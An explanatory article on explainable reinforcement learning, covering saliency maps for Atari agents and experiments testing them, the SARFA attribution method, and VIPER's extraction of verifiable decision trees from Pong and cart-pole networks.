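# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning and Control Agents: Techniques, Validation and Trust

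## Policies, explanations, proofs and trust: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after it acts, and no one tells it which action was right. Developers have trained programs this way to play board games and video games, steer robots and trade securities. The stronger programs usually store what they have learned in a neural network as a long list of numerical weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the program took a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the research field that tries to explain why these programs act as they do.

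### A robot on a strip of six cells

An agent is the system that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. The agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state, repeating this loop until the episode ends.

A robot starts in cell 1 of a strip of cells numbered 0 to 5 and can move left or right. Cell 0 holds a small treasure worth +1 and cell 5 a large one worth +10, and reaching either ends the episode. These rewards come from Treasure Grid, a 6-by-6 test world that *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes for experiments on faulty agents. The state is the cell number. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. On this strip it has four entries, one for each of cells 1 to 4.

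A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. From cell 1 the small treasure is one move away, so Q(1, left) = 1. The large one is four moves away, so with γ = 0.99, Q(1, right) = 0.99³ × 10 = 9.70, and the robot should go right. With γ = 0.3, Q(1, right) is only 0.27, and the best policy is to take the small treasure. Rachum and colleagues list this error, 0.3 in place of 0.99, among the faults they plan to plant in agents.

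| Cell | Left, γ = 0.99 | Right, γ = 0.99 | Left, γ = 0.3 | Right, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.70 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 9.61 | 9.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9.70 | 9.90 | 0.27 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 9.80 | 10.00 | 0.90 | 10.00 |

In cell 2, with γ = 0.99, the Q-value of a move in the wrong direction is only about 0.2 lower than that of a move in the right direction. The difference is small because a Q-value is calculated as if the robot follows the policy again after that one move, which means it turns round.

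Under the best policy, the Q-values obey a recursion called the Bellman optimality equation: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′), averaged over the possible next states s′. For cell 1 it gives 0 + 0.99 × 9.80 = 9.70, which is the correct value. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from guesses and after each move shifts Q(s, a) slightly towards the right-hand side of that equation. With four cells, the results fit in a table. When the state is a video-game screen, there are too many possible states to list in a table, so a neural network approximates the Q-values instead, and people can't read the network as they could a table.

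### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

A classifier is finished once it labels a photograph "cat", whereas the robot's first three moves to the right earn nothing and the reward comes only on the fourth. An accurate explanation of the first move therefore has to mention both that later reward and the robot's own later choices, since 9.70 is the right figure only if the robot keeps moving right.

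The policy also determines which states the agent reaches, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't change which photograph comes next. The short-sighted robot goes left from cell 1, which ends the episode. Its policy could have any entries for cells 2, 3 and 4, and no ordinary run would reveal them.

There are also no labelled correct answers to check the agent's actions against. A labelled data set records that a photograph shows a cat, but nobody has labelled "left" as wrong in cell 1, and given γ = 0.3 it is the best action available. The fault lies in the developer's choice of γ, and it is a fault only relative to what the developer wanted. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue on similar grounds that categories devised for explaining predictions fit reinforcement learning badly.

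### What the explanation is about, and where it comes from

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what their methods explain and how. A method can explain one action in one state, a sequence of moves, or the whole policy. For the robot, these explanations might be "it went right from cell 1 because 9.70 is greater than 1", "it crossed the strip without turning back because nothing on the way gives a reward", and "it always goes right".

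Methods of explanation vary with what is being explained, but the distinction between policies that are readable by design and those that need a separate explanation matters in almost every case. Some policies are readable by design because the developer made the agent learn a list of rules, a short equation or a decision tree from the start. An opaque policy needs a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced afterwards. One method is to train a surrogate policy, a simpler policy that imitates the original and is often a decision tree. Another is to compute an attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. An attribution drawn as a heat map over an image is called a saliency map. Both kinds of explanation are separate from the original policy and can be wrong about it.

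Saulières counts 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences, and suspects that this imbalance comes from the influence of classifier research, where a method explains either one decision or the whole model. Half of the policy-level works produce readable policies, either by learning one directly (54) or by fitting a surrogate (34).

In an earlier survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (the two surveys share a title), Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) instead classify explanations by the part of the agent they draw on: the features behind an immediate choice, the training process and reward structure, or long-term behaviour. The same method can fall into different categories under the two schemes. Milani and colleagues class a decision tree that imitates a network as feature importance, while Saulières classes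 it as a policy-level explanation and treats its ability to explain single actions as a by-product. Qing and colleagues object that the 2022 categories overlap, since a policy written as a program explains both long-term goals and individual choices. Saulières's scheme seems more useful for a reader with a specific question, because it separates the question from the technique.

Explanations of single actions and of whole policies can both miss a pattern in an agent's behaviour. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. Each play is a good choice on its own, so no single action needs explaining, and an explanation of the whole policy would bury the problem. The paper proposes defining a behaviour as any function that takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly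 the policy shows the pattern. For the robot, that could be the average probability of moving left across cells 1 to 4, which is 0 for the far-sighted policy and 0.25 for the short-sighted one. A user can then ask why the number is high.

### Testing, proof and fitness for use

Suppose the floor is wet throughout one episode in a hundred. A robot that moves right from cell 3 on a wet floor slides into a pit, which gives a reward of −5 and ends the episode. A sensor reports whether the floor is wet or dry, so there are eight states instead of four. With γ = 0.99, the best policy still moves right on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it moves left from cells 1, 2 and 3 and takes the small treasure.

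Suppose the developer ships "always go right" instead. Testing means running a policy a finite number of times and checking the results. In a hundred test episodes, the floor will be dry every time with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and then the policy passes every test. Verification means proving that the policy meets a formal specification for every state in a stated set, given a model of the environment. If the specification is "never enter the pit", the verifier only has to check the policy's action in cell 3 on a wet floor, the one state from which the model allows the agent to enter the pit. The policy goes right there, so it fails verification.

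"Always go right" explains this policy completely in three words, but the policy cannot be proved safe. A policy can therefore be explained to everyone's satisfaction without a proof of safety.

A policy can also be proved to meet a specification without being explained. If the rule is replaced with a network of ten thousand weights, an engineer can feed it all eight states, write down the eight actions and confirm that it goes left from cell 3 when the floor is wet. This is a complete proof for this specification, but it doesn't explain why the network goes left.

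A system with only eight states is easy to verify. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, methods that use knowledge of a system's design can give high confidence but did not scale to the large networks in practical use, so testers gave up formal guarantees and treated the system as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews the algorithms for black-box testing. Statistical model checking, which Saulières recommends to XRL researchers, lies between formal proof and black-box testing. Testers state a property formally, sample runs, and get a confidence score instead of the yes or no that a full proof would give.

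A proof is also only as good as its specification and its model. A robot that moves between cells 1 and 2 forever also never enters the pit, so proving that a policy avoids the pit doesn't show that it is useful. And if puddles can form in cell 2 but the model omits them, the proof doesn't apply to the real strip. Pezze and Young, in a textbook on software testing, reserve "validation" for checks against actual needs, including whether the specification captures them. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, use the term more broadly, for methods that include searching for failures, estimating how probable they are, formally analysing which states a system can reach, and explanation. In this broad sense, which suits learned policies better, validation is all the evidence that a policy is fit for its intended use, with testing, verification and review as parts of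 it. The terms have been slow to settle, and in 2018 Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* noted that the field still needed "some definitional work".

Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the original policy does. Suppose the surrogate for the good policy, which turns left when the floor is wet, is "always go right". Over 99 dry episodes and one wet one, the good policy makes 4 × 99 + 1 = 397 moves, and the surrogate agrees with 396 of them, a fidelity of 99.7%. Yet if the surrogate controlled the agent, it would walk into the pit in the wet episode. The high average makes it easy to miss this failure, which is the one case a safety reviewer cares about. A proof about a surrogate is therefore not yet a proof about the policy it imitates, even when fidelity is high.

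### Who is asking, and what would justify trust

Rachum and colleagues observe that developers want to know why an agent fails, end-users whether it deserves trust, and regulators who is accountable. High-stakes use involves at least four kinds of people. The developer of the short-sighted robot needs a useful cause, in this case that the discount is 0.3. A validator, who reviews someone else's policy, needs evidence about the cases the developer overlooked. The operator beside the machine needs to know when to take over, probably within seconds. An affected person, such as a loan applicant rejected by a credit model, may never see the policy and needs grounds on which to contest the result. The table of Q-values is very useful to the developer but useless to the applicant. In practice, the developer has come first. A 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which Rachum and colleagues cite,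 found that the main users of deployed explanation tools were engineers debugging a model.

An operator needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the agent is. Faced with "always go right", a well-calibrated operator leaves the robot alone on dry floors and stops it on wet ones. This requires knowing where the policy fails, not just feeling confident in it, but many studies measure that feeling of confidence. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains game-playing agents with small causal models. Its participants gave average ratings of 4.38 for being confident that the agents would act as explained and 4.00 for being able to anticipate their next moves, which the paper interprets as "a strong level of trust". *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested written explanations, generated by a language model, of the charts that explanation tools produce. In a sample of 63 participants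 separate from the main study, these explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.43 and perceived trust by 0.30, with about 85% of the rise in trust mediated by the rise in perceived understanding. Ratings alone can't show whether the same people would have relied less on a worse system. Milani and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may raise trust even when it has no grounding in how the agent decides.

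So a better argument for explanations is that they improve validation and thereby justify trust. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024) propose a procedure in which an agent explains its behaviour and a critic signals whether the explanation passes a test. If it fails, the agent offers alternatives, and developers use the feedback to bring the system closer to what they intended. The simpler argument, that people distrust opaque agents and explanations will remove that distrust, is a poor one, even though Qing and colleagues call the lack of explainability "the main bottleneck" for using such agents outside simulation.

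Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, would rather have regulators rely directly on validation. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. "Always go right" would be explainable but not yet valid, a class they consider unsuitable for high stakes. The proved network would be valid but opaque, which they can often accept where an explanation would be too burdensome. They say validation must not become an excuse for opacity and concede that opacity makes errors hard to detect, but this difficulty matters more than they allow. If an explanation leads a reviewer to notice the wet floor when a hundred test runs did not reveal it, the explanation has helped validate the system, so the two axes are not independent.

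Whether explanations do this for real agents, and whether anyone's reliance then improves, are empirical questions. There is less evidence on them than the number of methods would suggest. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 include a user study, and only 55 compare their explanations with those of another XRL method.

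## Saliency maps of Atari agents and the experiments that tested them

Much of the early work on explaining deep reinforcement learning used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent typically receives the last four screens in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. A neural network turns them into a few outputs. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each joystick action. In an actor-critic network, the actor gives each action a raw score called a logit, which a softmax function converts into a probability, and the critic estimates the value of the state. Researchers compute saliency maps for these outputs in several ways, which can produce different maps for the same screen.

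### How a program computes the map

A Jacobian map scores each pixel by a derivative, which measures how fast an output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) brought the method to game-playing agents. Near a given screen s₀, the Q-value is roughly linear, Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, and the map is w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀. If brightening one pixel of the ball by 0.01 raises Q(up) by 0.004, that pixel scores 0.4. Some papers, such as *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018), keep only the absolute value. A single backward pass through the network computes every score, so the maps take little compute. They are also hard to interpret, because a derivative can reflect a change that no real screen would ever show.

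Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, replaced the derivative with a blur. Their program makes a blurred copy A of the current frame I and mixes it into the original around one location (i, j):

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over several pixels. If the ball is there, its pixels smear and its position becomes uncertain. The program then runs the network on both versions and compares the logits, written π_u:

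S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

I′ is the altered frame, and the right-hand side is half the sum of the squared differences. The critic's formula is ½(V(I) − V(I′))². Repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 altered frames, and the program enlarges the resulting grid to cover the screen.

Suppose the logits for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0. Blurring the ball changes them to 0, 1 and 0, so the ball scores ½ × 2² = 2. Blurring part of the wall changes them to 1.9, 1 and 0, so that part scores ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Blurring the opponent's paddle lowers all three logits by 1, so the paddle scores ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5. That is three-quarters of the ball's score, but blurring the paddle doesn't change the agent's action probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

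Object saliency measures how much an action's value changes when a whole object is removed from the screen. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen, then paint over it in the background colour. The score is w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₋ₒ, a), where s₋ₒ is the screen without the object. If Q(right) in Ms. Pac-Man is 5.0 with a ghost present and 6.2 without it, the ghost scores −1.2 and counts as a "bad" object for that move. The squared formula removes the sign, so it doesn't show whether an object raises or lowers the action's value.

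Some agents also have attention layers, whose internal weights serve directly as a map.

### From a bright patch to a story about strategy

Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent low and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the saliency video highlighted the agent's own paddle and not the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfit to this opponent and was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the opponent.

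They did run one test with a known answer. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's next action. Control networks got random hint pixels. The team could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly highlighted the hints for the networks that could use them. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout agents was more robust, the share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps. The method can therefore find a region that the experimenter planted, but this is a much weaker result than establishing that an agent lures or aims.

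Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers had tested such explanations. In a survey of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents, all from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In every claim, researchers interpreted bright areas as the agent's focus. In 40 (87%), they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted, but only three of the 46 claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent ignored its oxygen gauge, so they ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. For the other two, Annasamy and Sycara changed the game. They placed an extra pellet beside a path that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it, as expected if it had memorised positions.

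Other claims were hard to test even in principle. One was that a Seaquest agent saw a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this unfalsifiable, which seems slightly harsh, since someone could swap the two sprites and count the shots. But nobody had done so, and "misunderstood" is too vague to establish what count would refute the claim.

Their remedy is a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

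The best-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it. In this claim, X is the bricks, R is the recognition of a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. A tester can then change the game while leaving X intact and check whether saliency follows X. Whether a change is fair depends on what else it alters, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three cases.

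| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

Saliency methods mostly work by distorting the screen. The game never draws a half-blurred ball, so the network's output on that screen may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones. A fat-hand intervention (the term comes from causal modelling) changes too much at once. Teleporting the player to see how the agent reacts to a new location also changes the player's distance from every enemy, so the tester can't tell which change mattered. A semantics-preserving intervention produces a screen that the game could draw and keeps the concept in question fixed.

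### Three tests that changed the game state

Atrey and colleagues ran their tests in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object. They trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and made all three kinds of saliency map.

If the agent recognises tunnels in Breakout, the tunnel should stay about equally bright on the saliency map when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, it was dimmer after a shift to the left and brighter after a shift to the right. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, so the team also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The brightness still didn't follow the tunnel. Much of what had looked like attention to tunnels was due to location on the screen, or something correlated with it.

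This result undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. It doesn't rule out aiming, because the team measured saliency after the shift, not where the agent then sent the ball. The result would also fit an agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in only one part of the wall.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player's sprite, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the team reset the displayed score to 0 every so often, set it to random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. If saliency tracks how the agent uses the score, changes in play should come with changes in the display's brightness on the maps.

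Play did change. Total reward differed from the original under all four alterations, typically because the agent died early. But the brightness of the score stayed close to its original course. With object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. (The main text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, whereas the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With so many time steps, a tiny correlation can be significant, and its size matters more here.)

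A more favourable reading of this result is that the map was right to mark the score as important, because the agent played differently when the score was wrong. But the map couldn't show how the agent depended on the score, or which changes to the score would do harm.

In the saliency maps, Amidar's enemies seemed to the team to grow brighter as they approached the player, suggesting that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. But over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, saliency showed no consistent relation to distance across the five enemies. When the team moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations between distance and saliency were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none were significant.

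The appendix repeats the test with perturbation saliency, and the results are more instructive. In ordinary play, all five enemies *were* brighter when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Atrey and colleagues treat these as no correlation, which understates them, since a person watching the video might well notice the pattern. After the team moved the enemies by hand, the relation disappeared for four of the five and was weak (−0.126) for the other. A viewer could therefore have noticed a real pattern and wrongly concluded that distance caused it.

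Two games and one training algorithm are too few to show how often explanations based on saliency maps fail. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and offer a way to test such explanations more than a judgment about agents. They recommend treating saliency maps as exploratory, a source of hypotheses that then need an experiment. The Amidar example supports that view quite well, because few people would have thought to alter the score display if the saliency map had not highlighted it.

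### SARFA: a map for one chosen action

Another response is to improve the map. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue that the earlier formulas fail to separate the reasons for the chosen action from everything else that affects the outputs. In their chess example, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but the older methods highlight it because removing it weakens White's whole position.

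Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), hides one feature at a time and combines two measurements. To measure specificity, it puts the Q-values through a softmax and takes Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share. To measure relevance, it sets the chosen action aside, puts the remaining Q-values through a softmax, and calculates how far that distribution has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It converts D into a similarity K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

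S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either input is low. The table shows the results of applying the three formulas to the earlier numbers, now treated as Q-values, with "up" as the chosen action.

| Effect of hiding a region | Up, stay, down | Perturbation | Object | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original screen) | 2, 1, 0 | – | – | – |
| The chosen action gets worse | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.62 |
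| All actions get equally worse | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A rejected action gets better | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA works as intended for the white queen (third row) but does less well on the last row. Puri and colleagues want a low score there because the hidden region matters to a different action, but Δp is large (0.42) and K falls only to 0.55, so the penalty is mild. The simple difference in Q-values gives zero for that row.

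Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the marks better than the older methods did. In a separate study, players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without them. However, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that agreement with human experts shows only that a map matches human reasoning, and the agent may reason differently.

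They therefore tested five methods, including SARFA and the Greydanus blur, against the network itself, using DQN agents for four Atari games and 1,000 screens from each game. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change drastically. The blur method's maps depended little on the output layer compared with those of a similar method that covers regions with a plain patch. This is a bad sign for explaining a choice, because the output layer turns the network's features into values for particular actions. In another test they began with a fully obscured screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest on the saliency map, to see how quickly the agent's original output returned. The methods that did well at recovering the value of the state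 differed considerably from those that did well at recovering the advantage of the chosen action, so the right map depends on which of the two someone wants explained.

None of these checks involves changing the game, so a map can pass all of them and still support a false story about strategy.

### Later tests: an enemy paddle and a wall of bricks

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained Pong agents whose saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is where a sensible player would look. When they made the enemy's paddle invisible, the agents could no longer catch the ball. The built-in enemy follows the ball up and down, and the agents had learned to rely on its paddle as a guide to the ball's height.

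Hiding the paddle is a distortion in Atrey's terms, because the invisible enemy keeps playing. A second version of the game, in which the enemy stands still after returning the ball, is a better test because it keeps everything visible and breaks only the correlation between the enemy's position and the ball's. Agents did worse there too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, build such versions by overwriting the console's memory to reset the enemy to its previous height whenever the ball moves towards the agent. They conclude that altering the environment is the only way to expose the agents' reliance on the enemy explicitly. The saliency map correctly marked the enemy's paddle, but the agent was using the paddle to find the ball, rather than watching its opponent as a viewer would naturally assume.

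Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to more than 200 altered versions of 33 games. Human players tested on 15 alterations improved on 13, while agents' scores mostly fell sharply. Blüml and colleagues attribute the falls to shortcuts like the one in Pong. The evidence for a shortcut is strong in Pong itself. But in a game such as Freeway, where they stopped all the cars, an agent might fail because it had never seen a stationary car, and a lower score isn't enough to tell whether that or a shortcut was the cause.

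The best recent evidence for saliency comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To measure each object's share of the agent's "attention", they add up the saliency of the object's pixels and average over 50 fixed screens. Their main saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

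In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% in agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. If those shares reflect what the agents use, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the DQN agents far more. With the bricks recoloured, the DQN agents' scores fell almost to zero during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks affected no agent.

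This is roughly what Atrey and colleagues had asked for, although recolouring tests only whether an agent depends on how the bricks look. The two groups of algorithms also differ in many ways besides attention. Beylier and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN learns. With smaller buffers, DQN agents paid less attention to the bricks and coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

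The same experiments also show how much of a map can come from the method rather than from what the agent has learned. In a custom version of Pong, three alternative saliency methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. Doubling the size of the ball substantially raised its share of the saliency, even in an untrained network. Comparing agents on the same screens, as in Breakout, largely avoids this problem, but most people have used saliency to make a single map of a single agent, which is still subject to it.

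Researchers on all sides of this dispute lack a complex system with known workings on which to test saliency methods. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose using the console itself. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 in software so that researchers can compute how a pixel on the screen depends on the joystick or a byte of the game's program, using derivatives. Their versions match the reference emulator's memory and screens exactly on all 64 supported games. A researcher can now use a saliency method to identify which part of the machine produced a given pixel, then check the answer. So far they have demonstrated this only for the path from joystick to screen, and the derivatives are approximations, because the real machine switches between discrete states and has none. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on a neural network, but one that succeeds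 could still be wrong about why an agent moved its paddle, because the known mechanism is the console's, not the agent's.

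## Decision trees extracted from Pong and cart-pole networks, and what was proved about them

A decision tree spells out the whole rule for choosing actions, whereas a saliency map can show that a Pong agent's choices depend on the enemy's paddle, but not how. Each internal node of the tree compares an input with a threshold ("is the ball's height above 90?"), each answer leads to another node, and each leaf gives an action. A person can follow any decision from the top of the tree to a leaf, and a computer can translate the tree into linear inequalities and prove properties of it.

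In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) mainly wanted to prove properties of learned policies. They judged neural networks too complex to verify efficiently, so they trained a network, used it to train a decision tree, and verified the tree. Much later work on tree policies builds on their algorithm, VIPER, or offers an alternative to it.

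### From network to tree

The trained network acts as an oracle, meaning that VIPER can ask it for the best action and the Q-values in any state. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. Run the agent for several episodes. The network controls it in the first round, and the latest tree controls it in every later round.
2. Label each state visited with the action the network would have taken there.
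3. Add these labelled states to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new sample from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions.
5. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time, each time picking the test that best separates the actions.

VIPER returns the best tree from all its rounds. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each for Atari Pong. If a network gives only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values.

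Apart from step 4, this is an older algorithm called DAGGER ("dataset aggregation"). DAGGER lets the tree control the agent because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit. On the robot's strip of cells, the good policy turns left immediately when the floor is wet. If that policy controlled every episode, the data would never include cell 3 on a wet floor, and a tree that always goes right would look almost perfect. Once that tree takes control, the robot moves through cells 1, 2 and 3 into the pit in the first wet episode. The oracle then labels all three states "left", and the next tree can learn from them.

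The weight in step 4 is how much return the robot would lose by taking the worst possible action. On a dry floor with γ = 0.99, it is 9.70 − 1.00 = 8.70 in cell 1, where a wrong move ends the episode with the small treasure. It is only about 0.20 in each of the other cells, where the robot can turn round again. A run across the strip visits each cell once, but cell 1 makes up about 94% of the new sample. In cell 3 on a wet floor, the weight is 0.98 − (−5) = 5.98, about thirty times its dry-floor weight.

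### Why weighting critical states gives smaller trees

Without weights, a tree-fitting algorithm penalizes every disagreement with the network equally, so it uses nodes to copy how the network moves the paddle while the ball is far away, even if those movements rarely affect the score. Adding weights makes it use most of its nodes for states where a wrong move loses a point.

In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, and DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is VIPER's accuracy in critical states, although they didn't test this separately.

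A mathematical result also supports using the weights. When the tree takes action a in state s, the loss from that choice is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V and Q assume that the network takes over afterwards. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up along the tree's own path, equal on average how much less reward the tree earns than the network. If "always go right" controls the robot in a wet episode, and we ignore discounting, the losses in cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 6. The total, 6, is the difference between the +1 that the good policy collects and the −5 in the pit. The weight in step 4 is the largest loss that any action can cause in a given state.

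This gives a bound on the lost reward that grows more slowly with episode length than DAGGER's, provided the new policy is accurate in critical states. The bound assumes a kind of model that is easier to optimise than a decision tree, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic with good theoretical motivation.

The tenfold reduction may also not be general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared weighted and unweighted data on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of the same size did about equally well on average. They suggest that their oracle's Q-values may have been poor, or that the result differed because their trees used more flexible tests and were limited by number of leaves instead of depth. So the weights probably help most when the Q-values are accurate and the tests are simple.

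### Four properties of four small trees

Bastani and colleagues first checked robustness, which needs no model of the game. A policy is ε-robust at a state if changing each input by up to ε never changes the action. For each leaf of the tree that gives a different action, a small optimisation problem finds the distance to the nearest state that leads to that leaf. The shortest of these distances is the largest safe ε. For the 769-node Pong tree, this calculation took under 3 seconds at each of five random states, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

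They also trained a network on the same inputs and checked it at the same five states with Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017. Four of the checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. The tree is clearly easier to analyse, but the result is modest. It shows that small input errors won't change the paddle's movement at those five states, but not whether the movement is a good one.

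Proving that a policy never loses requires equations for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues didn't have them for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version in which a ball bounces around a box with a paddle at the bottom and no opponent. They trained a network that scored the maximum 250 in 50 test games, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

They then tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If that is true for every starting state, it is true again after each return, so the tree never loses. The ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear, so the claim becomes a formula of linear inequalities. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, searched for values that would make the formula false.

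Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. This failure had not appeared in fifty perfect games. Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand, found a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. Each check took under 5 seconds.

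This is a good but narrow argument for readable policies. The solver found the fault without anyone understanding the tree. Readability made the repair easy, because people could see which part of the tree was responsible and change only that part.

The next system was cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. A tree with a single test was enough to earn the perfect reward of 200. The Z3 solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays close to upright from every starting state in a small box. But the proof covers only the first ten time steps, and it uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly vertical.

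Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that a cart-pole policy was stable, meaning that the system settles back to upright from any start near it. They retrained the agent without the requirement to move right. The new tree again earned a perfect reward, but neither it nor the network was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, and a pole that swings back and forth forever can do this.

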